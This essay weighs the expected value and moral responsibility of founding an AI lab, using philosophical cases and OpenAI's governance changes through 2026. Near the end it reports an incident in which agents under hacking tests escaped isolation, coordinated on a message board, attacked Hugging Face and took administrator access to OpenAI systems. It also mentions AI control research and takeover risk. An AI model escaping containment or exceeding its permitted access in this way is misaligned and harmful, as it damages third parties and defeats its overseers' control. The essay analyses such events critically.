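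The model can be useful without exact figures, because the threshold depends only on the ratios between A, B and D. If all three are ten times larger, the threshold is still 3/7. A donor who has no idea how likely a catastrophe is can still ask whether the harm from acceleration is closer to a tenth of the possible benefit or to nine tenths.

We can also solve for the largest A at which founding the lab makes sense. If q is 0.7, B is 6 and D is 1, A must be below 3.9. A founder who went ahead on those figures was assuming that the harm from acceleration would be less than about two thirds of the most good the lab could do, and critics can ask what reason the founder had to believe that.

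### Cluelessness

A deeper objection is that the effects may be too tangled for anyone to tell whether they are good or bad overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the first, helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator a century later, but so might not helping her. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

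In *complex cluelessness*, we have definite reasons to think one action would have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The bednets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good.

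Founding an AI lab looks like a case of complex cluelessness. Even safety research, the most obvious part of B, might do harm. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that, without regulation, careful labs will adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless labs move ahead. *AI Safety* (2024) compares safety measures to the chalk that helps a doomed rock climber get higher before she falls. This comparison works only if safety research can't prevent the failure and the failure will be worse the later it comes.

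Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further, arguing that we can't say whether such work does more good than harm. He estimates the effects of research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to. In one pair of estimates, he changes only how good a future run by fairly benevolent humans would be, and the total goes from +0.0058 to −0.0122. In another, the research raises the chance of an AI takeover instead of lowering it, and the total goes from +0.0005 to −0.0045. He admits that he made the numbers up, but argues that we have no grounds for choosing more precise ones.

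A contest in August 2026 drew 76 essays in reply. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the three judges did not significantly change their minds, although DiGiovanni was one of them. Another judge, Jesse Clifton, gave the example of continuing to work for "a relatively responsible AI lab". Staying might be the best choice on one reasonable set of probabilities but a terrible one on another, under which it is better to leave and push for a pause in AI development.

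I think the objection weakens the model without defeating it. DiGiovanni asks about all the consequences of an action, across the whole future and even for alien civilisations. The sign of a lab, as defined here, concerns only the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on the value of a human future, which flips his first pair of estimates. His second pair is harder to set aside, because we may not know whether a lab makes a takeover more likely.

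Greaves herself doubts how deep the problem goes. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people decide without feeling paralysed. A contributor to *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* also struggled to think of a clear case where one new consideration had turned a confident estimate from good to bad.

If somebody can say only that A lies between 1 and 5, the expected value at q = 0.7 ranges from +2.9 to −1.1. One rule that Greaves considers permits any action unless an alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Under that rule, founding the lab and staying out are both permissible, so the founders have some defence, as does equally everyone who refused to help them.

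### Promises of different weights

The model also treats a lab's promises as a single package, though a lab can keep some and break others. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and classifies each as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. The revision of Anthropic's framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 involved 61 commitments and five material changes.

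We can adapt the formula by giving each promise its own q, B and D, adding up the results, and subtracting A once at the end. It then becomes clear that counting promises can mislead. Suppose a lab makes ten promises, and one of them, to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, accounts for 4 of the 6 units of B. If the lab keeps the other nine and breaks that one, it has kept 90% of its promises, but the result is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. If it keeps only the promise to pause, the result is +1. (Both sums assume that breaking promises causes the full unit of D.)

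The most valuable promises may also be the hardest to keep. Carlsmith lists things that Anthropic is well placed to do, such as raising the alarm at the right time, but is wary of relying on it to do them if that would cripple its business. Suppose B is equally likely to be 10 or 2. If it is 10, keeping the promises means giving up a lot of revenue, and the lab keeps them with probability 0.5. If it is 2, keeping them costs little, and the probability is 0.9. The averages are still 6 and 0.7, as in the original example, but the expected value falls from +1.9 to +1.1 because the lab is less likely to keep its promises when they are worth more.

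## Starting a project that others may later abandon

In the model, q is the probability that a lab keeps its promises, whoever makes the decisions, but it matters who does. If the founder will still be in charge, q is partly a forecast of her own choices, and it seems odd for her to treat those as outside her control. If her successors, her investors or a government will decide, she can only forecast their choices. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people should plan around their own future failings, and their standard example is an unreliable professor.

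### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never does the work, the student will get no offer at all. She is able to do the work, but if she agrees, she won't do it. Should she agree?

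Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in their 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen retell it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge an option by what would actually happen if she took it, so they think she ought to decline. *Possibilists* judge it by whether it is part of the best course of action she could take over the rest of her life. Agreeing is part of that course, so they think she ought to agree and then do the work. Both camps accept that she can do the work, but they disagree about whether her avoidable failure should affect what she does now.

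A founder who will later weaken her own lab's promises is in the same position. In the earlier example, the lab was worth +4 if it kept its promises, −3 if it broke them and 0 if nobody founded it. An actualist would tell this founder not to start the lab, while a possibilist would tell her to start it and keep its promises.

The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own vices. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help only because she is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague would have that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, although he could kill nobody. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to kill the one. By the same logic, a chief executive could defend loosening a safety commitment this year by saying, truthfully, that she would otherwise scrap it next year,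 although most people would tell her to do neither.

Jackson and Pargetter had a partial answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes. They thought that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but her duty to say no exists only because she wouldn't write. If she said yes and wrote, that duty would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought to do. This leaves room to criticise her, but it doesn't help her much in deciding what to tell the student.

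Possibilism has the opposite problem, because it can recommend an act that predictably ends in disaster. Suppose the student will commit suicide if no offer comes. Possibilists still think Procrastinate ought to agree, even though she won't do the work and the student will die as a result. They usually reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and do the work, and a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't do it. This brings them close to the actualists in practice, but they can still fault her for not doing the work.

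Possibilists also have to explain why a friend who knows her well should surely advise her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman accepted this and argued that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should not tell him to turn right.

A donor to an AI lab is in much the same position as the friend. The founder may have an obligation to start the lab and keep its promises, but a donor who expects her to break them still shouldn't fund it. A possibilist can agree, because the donor doesn't control the founder's later choices.

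### What a founder can settle at the start

*Securitism* is a view between the two. Securitists ask which courses of action a person can secure now by forming an intention she would act on. If Procrastinate would fail to do the work only because she would say yes without meaning it, she can say yes and mean it, so she ought to. If no resolution she could make today would get her to do the work next week, she should decline. Securitists treat the parts of a person's future that she cannot now secure as facts to plan around, like other people's conduct.

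A founder who would break her promise only because she never meant it has no excuse for not founding the lab, since she could mean it. Another founder might be sincere but give way after ten years of competition. Her resolve today can't guarantee what she will do then, but a legal arrangement might, such as one that lets an outside body block a change. If such an arrangement would work, she should found the lab with it in place. If nothing available to her would work, she should be as wary of her future self as she would be of a stranger.

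Critics object that securitism still excuses vices that run deep enough, and that it can require people with such vices to do terrible things. That is a serious problem for a general theory of morality. But securitism is useful for judging labs because it directs attention to what a founder could have arranged at the start, which outsiders can often check.

All of this assumes there is a settled fact about what the founder would do, but in practice she has only probabilities to go on. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman argue that there is no such fact, because people act freely only if the future is open. They conclude that people should choose the act with the highest expected value. This rule is useful even to someone who rejects their view of free will, and the model's formula for V is the same calculation.

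In their example, a doctor, Stella, can give a patient, Bob, two injections. Both together cure him, but the first alone kills him. Suppose there is an even chance that Stella will give the second injection if she gives the first. If Bob's illness is mild, a cure might, for illustration, be worth 10, leaving him ill 0 and killing him −1,000. Starting the treatment then has an expected value of −495, so she should leave him alone. If the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, a cure might be worth 1,000 and doing nothing −990, with killing him still at −1,000. Starting now has an expected value of 0, far better than −990. Founders who expect a reckless company to build dangerous AI without them think the world is like the dying Bob, while many of their critics think it is more like the mildly ill Bob.

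### When somebody else will decide

Suppose instead that the founder will keep her word while she is there, but her successors, investors or government will break it. The best outcome is still a lab that keeps its promises. She can found the lab, write its rules and choose some of its people, but she can't guarantee that outcome. Possibilists ask only for the best that a person herself can do, so they have no reason to ignore what others will do with the lab afterwards. On this question they agree with actualists and securitists that she should predict what others will do and plan around it.

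The worry about excuses also doesn't apply to a founder who stays out because she expects investors to take over. Procrastinate uses her own fault as a reason when she declines because she would let the student down, but the founder's reason is what investors would do.

The successor can't justify breaking the promise by pointing out that everyone saw it coming, because keeping it is his choice. A founder can later be in the successor's position. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and was still running it when it published principles that omitted the promise to step aside for a rival. The omission was a matter of choice for him, while a donor in 2015 could only have tried to predict it.

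A prediction can be reasonable and turn out wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate usually concerns *objective* obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including those the person doesn't know. By that standard, Jonas should not have founded his lab, since his successor dropped its promises. The decision verdict corresponds to *subjective* obligations, which depend on the person's beliefs or evidence. Even an actualist could approve of his choice by that standard.

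### Does a later act break the chain?

Even when a founder could have predicted the drift, somebody else carried it out. Lawyers have long had to decide when a later person's act relieves an earlier person of responsibility for the result. The classic account is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, which the legal philosopher John Gardner discusses in an entry of the same title.

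Gardner imagines a man who survives a stabbing but drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. He was in the ambulance because of the stabbing, so the stabbing contributed to his death, but a court would probably not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. Lawyers call the collapse a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. Hart and Honoré thought that people who ask for a cause are looking for something out of the ordinary, and stop tracing events back when they reach a new and independent cause. They thought deliberate human choices were especially strong candidates for that cause. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Andrew Summers argues that experiments in psychology support both ideas.

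A successor's free decision to drop a promise may not break the chain of causation if it was predictable, although it otherwise looks like the sort of act that would. In the English case of Dorset Yacht, a government department sent young offenders on a rehabilitative trip to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Gardner explains that a court may well not treat such behaviour as a break in the chain, and can then hold the department responsible for the damage. In a criminal trial, the department would normally be at most an accomplice.

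Gardner suggests that courts are partly deciding who should bear which risks. A person bears more of the risk when she gives others a reason to act than when she gives them only an opportunity. A founder who takes money from investors who expect a return gives them a reason to press for weaker promises. If a careless rival copies her published research, she may have given the rival only an opportunity. On this test, she is more responsible for drift that her investors cause than for what a stranger does with her work.

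The attacker's responsibility may also depend on whether he could have foreseen how the victim would die. If the stabbing had happened beside a dock, anyone could have foreseen that the victim might fall in and drown. But if he drowned because the bridge collapsed under the ambulance, the attacker could still argue that the collapse was extraordinary. Similarly, a lab's critics have to show that its founders should have expected it to abandon its promises and cause a catastrophe that way. It isn't enough that the founders knew AI might cause a catastrophe, which they said themselves.

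We can hold the successor fully responsible for breaking the promise and still ask what the founder contributed, because blaming the successor does not necessarily reduce the founder's share. Gardner points out that if one man hires another to commit a murder, the killer's causal contribution seems to be the same as if nobody had hired him.

### Degrees of complicity

Courts mostly treat causal responsibility as a yes-or-no question. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) give a way to grade it. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are *co-principals*, and each bears full responsibility. By these definitions, a founder who stays on the board and wrongly votes to drop a promise is a co-principal in dropping it, while one who has already left is at most complicit.

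In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Joseph Reagle writes their measure of blame as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the person's contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong and whether it could be reversed. S is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the person's own responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew both that she was contributing and that the act was wrong. Culpable ignorance counts too, so a founder does not avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out.

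Suppose dropping a pause commitment has a badness of 10, and neither the founder nor a donor wanted it to happen, so S is 0. If both had some reason to expect it, R might be 0.5. The founder's blame is then 3 if her contribution was 0.6, and the donor's is 0.5 if the donor's contribution was 0.1. If the founder could not have foreseen it, R is 0, and so is her blame, however much she contributed. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but R multiplies everything else, so the size of a contribution matters only if the outcome was foreseeable. If the lab dropped the commitment for good reasons, there may be no wrong to be complicit in.

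Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be justified. An aid organisation may have to give supplies to a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. This may be the right decision, but they would still call the contribution a wrong, even though the aid workers meant well. A founder who took a reasonable risk could accept the same judgment of her own contribution if her lab later did harm.

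### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project during the Second World War for safety reasons that later ceased to apply. He worked in England and then at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he explained that he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany. He later came to think the deterrence argument was folly.

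Rotblat's fear of a German bomb was groundless. According to *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a first-person account in Times Higher Education, the German project had effectively folded by 1942, before the American one began in earnest. The Allied scientists did not know this, and any verdict on Rotblat's decision to join should consider that he had little chance of correcting his mistake.

Rotblat's evidence changed after he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said that he could see the enormous effort the Americans needed, and realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it in time. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. He recalled that in March, General Leslie Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given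 up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The following August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Rotblat did roughly what a possibilist would have asked of him when he joined while his reason held and left once it was gone. An actualist who considered only his own later conduct would also have had little to object to. But the bomb's use depended on other people, so any case against his joining must rest on what he should have expected of them. A government at war is likely to use a weapon it has built, whereas a bridge collapse is hard to foresee. Others freely decided to bomb Japan, but their decision was too predictable to relieve the scientists of responsibility for the result.

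In Lepora and Goodin's terms, Rotblat did not share the purpose of using the bomb, and his contribution was probably small, since the project succeeded without him. His responsibility grew in March 1944, when Groves told him the project had a different aim. Staying for another nine months is harder to defend than his decision to join. His best defence is that Germany might still have found a shortcut to the bomb, which would make staying the lesser evil.

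Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, yet they stayed. Rotblat wrote that the most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most scientists, he thought, had no moral scruples and left the decision about the bomb's use to others. Anyone who joined expecting the work to stop when the German threat ended was relying on all these people to want to stop.

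Forty years later, Rotblat could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation, though he did not offer this as a defence. He thought people abandon their moral principles once a war begins.

### When drift counts against the founder

If a founder breaks her own promise, possibilists blame her for breaking it but not for founding the lab, because she could have kept her word. Actualists also treat the breach as a reason against founding the lab. Securitists treat it as one only if nothing she could have resolved or arranged at the start would have prevented the breach. If other people break the promise, all three groups can treat that as a reason against founding the lab, provided she could have foreseen it.

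That criticism requires that the drift was foreseeable, but foreseeability isn't enough. Jonas foresaw a 25% chance that his lab would drift, but by his figures the lab was worth founding as long as the chance was below two thirds. A critic would need evidence, available at the time, that the chance was above two thirds.

A founder can also be at fault when the odds favour going ahead. Rotblat had no say in who would control the bomb, but founders usually write their lab's first rules. Suppose a stricter bylaw would have cut the chance of drift at Jonas's lab from 25% to 10%, without any downside. The expected chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 8.75% to 8.3%. If he knew about the bylaw, he was wrong to found the lab without it and is partly responsible for the drift that followed, even though founding a lab was the right decision.

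## OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders wrote its first rules in 2015, and over the next ten years its leaders replaced most of them. In the model, a change can raise A (the harm from speeding up AI), lower B (the good the lab does by keeping its promises) or lower q (the probability that it keeps them). Several of OpenAI's changes did more than one of these, though the earliest may have done some good.

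### The non-profit and its Charter

OpenAI had no shareholders, which made its other promises easier to believe and so supported q. Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi. They report that the articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure non-profit, and programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. Founding OpenAI broke no promise, but it added a competitor to the field, so any A that OpenAI is responsible for starts with its founding.

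OpenAI dropped its promise of openness first. American charities describe their mission in their yearly tax filings, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 description included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI deleted in 2018. If Scott Alexander was right that open research would help the most careless developer, dropping this founding promise lowered A.

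In the same year, OpenAI added the Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. A race is probably most dangerous near the end, so the clause raised B. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter's other commitment, to stay at the cutting edge, pointed towards a higher A.

Farrow and Marantz suggest that the clause may already have taken effect. In June 2025 Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started", which they call arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing. But the clause also requires a careful rival that is closer to AGI than OpenAI is, and Altman's remark doesn't establish that there was one. OpenAI left the promise out of its 2026 principles but has not formally withdrawn it. The Charter was still on its website in September 2026 with the clause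 intact, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition adds that OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the obligation.

### Capped profits and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them returns up to a limit. The non-profit owned the company, but the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to how well OpenAI was serving its mission. But Willison's comparison of them shows that OpenAI went on describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every filing up to 2023, even though it had begun taking investors in 2019.

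The new money paid for more computing power, which raised A. It also gave investors a reason to press for weaker promises, which lowered q. B changed less, because the non-profit stayed in control and the cap limited what anyone could gain by ignoring the mission.

The deal with Microsoft, the main investor, may have weakened OpenAI's promise to help a rival more than its other promises. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping that promise at the top, and Altman had agreed to it. Farrow and Marantz report that as the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this.

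If OpenAI would have honoured the clause with probability 0.7, and Microsoft would have agreed half the time, the probability that OpenAI keeps the promise falls to 0.35, even if nobody at OpenAI has become less sincere. Amodei's 80% may still be too high, because the Charter commits OpenAI to *assisting* a rival, which doesn't require a merger. A veto over mergers would not prevent OpenAI from stopping its competing work and lending the rival its researchers.

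Holden Karnofsky, a director whose grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, objected to the new structure for a different reason. He thought the deal severely undervalued the non-profit. Notes from the time record him as voting against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Either way, the board went ahead with the deal after hearing his objection.

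### The attempt to remove Altman

A *mission guardian* is a person or body with legal power to put the mission above investors' interests. At OpenAI this was the non-profit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, after Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show that Altman should not be running the company.

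In 2015, Altman had described to Musk a board veto over dangerous releases, and one of the board's later grievances concerned a release in India. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention it to the directors during many hours of briefing, and one director was leaving a meeting when an employee told her about it.

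OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's dismissal, Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his part in it, and Altman came back. Sutskever and several of the others who had voted to remove Altman left the board. Tech Brew notes that the subsequent inquiry produced no written report.

Altman's defenders have a case. Farrow and Marantz concede that Sutskever's documents contain no single conclusive piece of evidence, only a long series of alleged deceptions that might each be dismissed on its own. The board may have failed to persuade its staff because it handled the dismissal badly, and a better-prepared board might have succeeded. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not run the company without the people who wanted him back.

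That makes the episode hard to place in the model. If OpenAI had depended on its staff and investors in this way since 2019, q was already low and the crisis only revealed it. But the crisis also lowered q, because the directors who had been willing to act left, and their replacements had seen what happened to them.

### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told them the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

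Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it never got anything close to the promised 20%. One source said that nobody told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The 1–2% that the *New Yorker*'s sources reported is less than half of even 5%, although it may be a share of a larger, later total.

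The third version would have allowed a slow start, but in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage worsened after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, though one said it had been there from the beginning.

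Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would rely more on rigorous testing of the models it was developing and less on theories about future ones. That is a reasonable view of safety research and could justify closing the team, but it doesn't explain why managers refused the team chips while the pledge was in effect. According to the *New Yorker*, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic.

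The broken pledge lowered B, since research on controlling very advanced AI was a large part of what OpenAI was supposed to contribute. It is also evidence that q was lower than it looked. If Murati was right, OpenAI had publicly promised something it could not have expected to deliver.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

Gioino reports that in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company restructured. That December it proposed to become an ordinary public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the non-profit would be entirely separate and do philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

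To make this change, OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to. But both states pressed it to change the plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and it agreed to keep the non-profit in charge. Under the October 2025 deal, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

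Gioino describes this as the non-profit giving up 74% of its control, but here ownership and control are separate. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares. As long as it keeps them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The memorandum also contains these conditions:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
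- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and at least one other Foundation director must also stay off it within a year.
- The company must publish the Charter and report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
- Bonta gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

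The deal abolished the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had set to guard against the temptation of unlimited profit. This lowered q and probably increased A by making it easier to raise money. The conditions raise q again, but only to a limited extent. Not For Private Gain describes safety and security as the narrow area where the non-profit kept total control, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions fall within it.

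The campaigners called the outcome a major loss for the public. That is fair by the standard of 2015, when OpenAI had no investors, but the deal is substantially better for the mission than the December 2024 plan. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for that improvement.

### "Safely"

At about the same time, OpenAI cut its long mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The change appeared in its tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025. The removal of the word "safely" drew most of the attention. Willison's comparison of the filings shows that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although Gioino reports that it was in every earlier filing. The filings had mentioned "safe AI" in some form since 2016, so the new version was the first without any reference to safety. The same edit removed the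 phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return.

OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim, who first noticed the edit, thinks it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. The mission-only condition partly addresses this, because directors still have to set profit aside when they decide a safety question. But they must then decide it by what benefits humanity, and a director who wants to release a model can usually argue that people will benefit from having it. The edit probably lowered q a little, but it matters less than the end of the cap, which changed what investors stand to gain.

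### A year under the conditions

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the conditions in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because it found no evidence to the contrary. It found three potential breaches, concerning the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources, and the independence of the company's directors. OpenAI complied only partly with a condition on protecting teenagers and others, and the remaining three were uncertain or not yet due.

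One of those three was the second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment that month met the condition. By the first anniversary of the deal, two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the board of the company they oversee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not the intent. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares.

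The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff. The Foundation is partly responsible for any lack of staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But nine of that board's 11 members are also directors of the company, so they would be on both sides of any such request.

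The conditions met their hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and other reports:

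| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin communicating on an improvised message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
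| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and around 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

Even a careful lab could have an accident while testing dangerous models, so an accident alone doesn't show that a lab has drifted. Not For Private Gain points out that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after testers mistakenly left them unconfined, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The decisions people at OpenAI made beforehand are better evidence of drift. They resumed testing three days after the crash, and the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests, although OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring.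 Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, the strongest of the conditions could not have worked.

Bonta sued in November 2026. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incidents are self-reported rather than confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew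 Pusateri told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. A year earlier he had accepted the restructuring on the basis that the Foundation would hold the company to its mission. Six months before the suit, a coalition of more than 50 groups had urged him to revisit that deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

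### What survives, and what the money bought

The Foundation's control is more than a formality. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. An ordinary technology company has no outside committee that can delay a model. The two delays may have been minor, since their details are not public, but they are the best evidence that the surviving safeguards work.

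The Foundation also had an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the total. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor (2026), said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as part of a programme that includes independent testing of AI models and research into making them safer.

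Only some of this spending belongs in B. Research on Alzheimer's disease, another of the Foundation's priorities, may do a great deal of good without affecting the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all of the endowment depends on OpenAI's share price, so when the Safety and Security Committee stops a lucrative release, it makes its own charity poorer. The mission-only rule requires directors to disregard this, but they will still be aware of it.

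The most practical defence of the restructuring is that a charity could not have paid for frontier AI. OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion. By the spring of 2026 it had completed a $122 billion funding round, according to insider.gr's *OpenAI*. It was also on course to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It is hard to imagine donors covering that. If OpenAI had remained a pure non-profit, it would probably have fallen far behind.

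This is a good argument for taking investors, provided that OpenAI needed to be at the frontier to do any good, as its founders believed. But the money that keeps a lab at the frontier also raises A, so a defender cannot count the capital as a pure benefit. The need for capital also doesn't explain every change, since OpenAI could have taken investors and still given the Superalignment team its chips.

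Investors also have expectations. In December 2026, with a public share sale planned for the following year, Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). That standard will be hard to meet for safety research that becomes useful only when AI is much more capable.

### Three readings of the record

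People who agree on all these events can still disagree about whether OpenAI has made the world safer.

Some critics think that founding OpenAI was always going to do harm, a view that depends on A being larger than B. If they are right, the profit cap, the board and the Charter were never going to matter much. The history of OpenAI's structure can't confirm that A is larger, because it shows what happened to the promises and not how much OpenAI sped up the arrival of dangerous AI.

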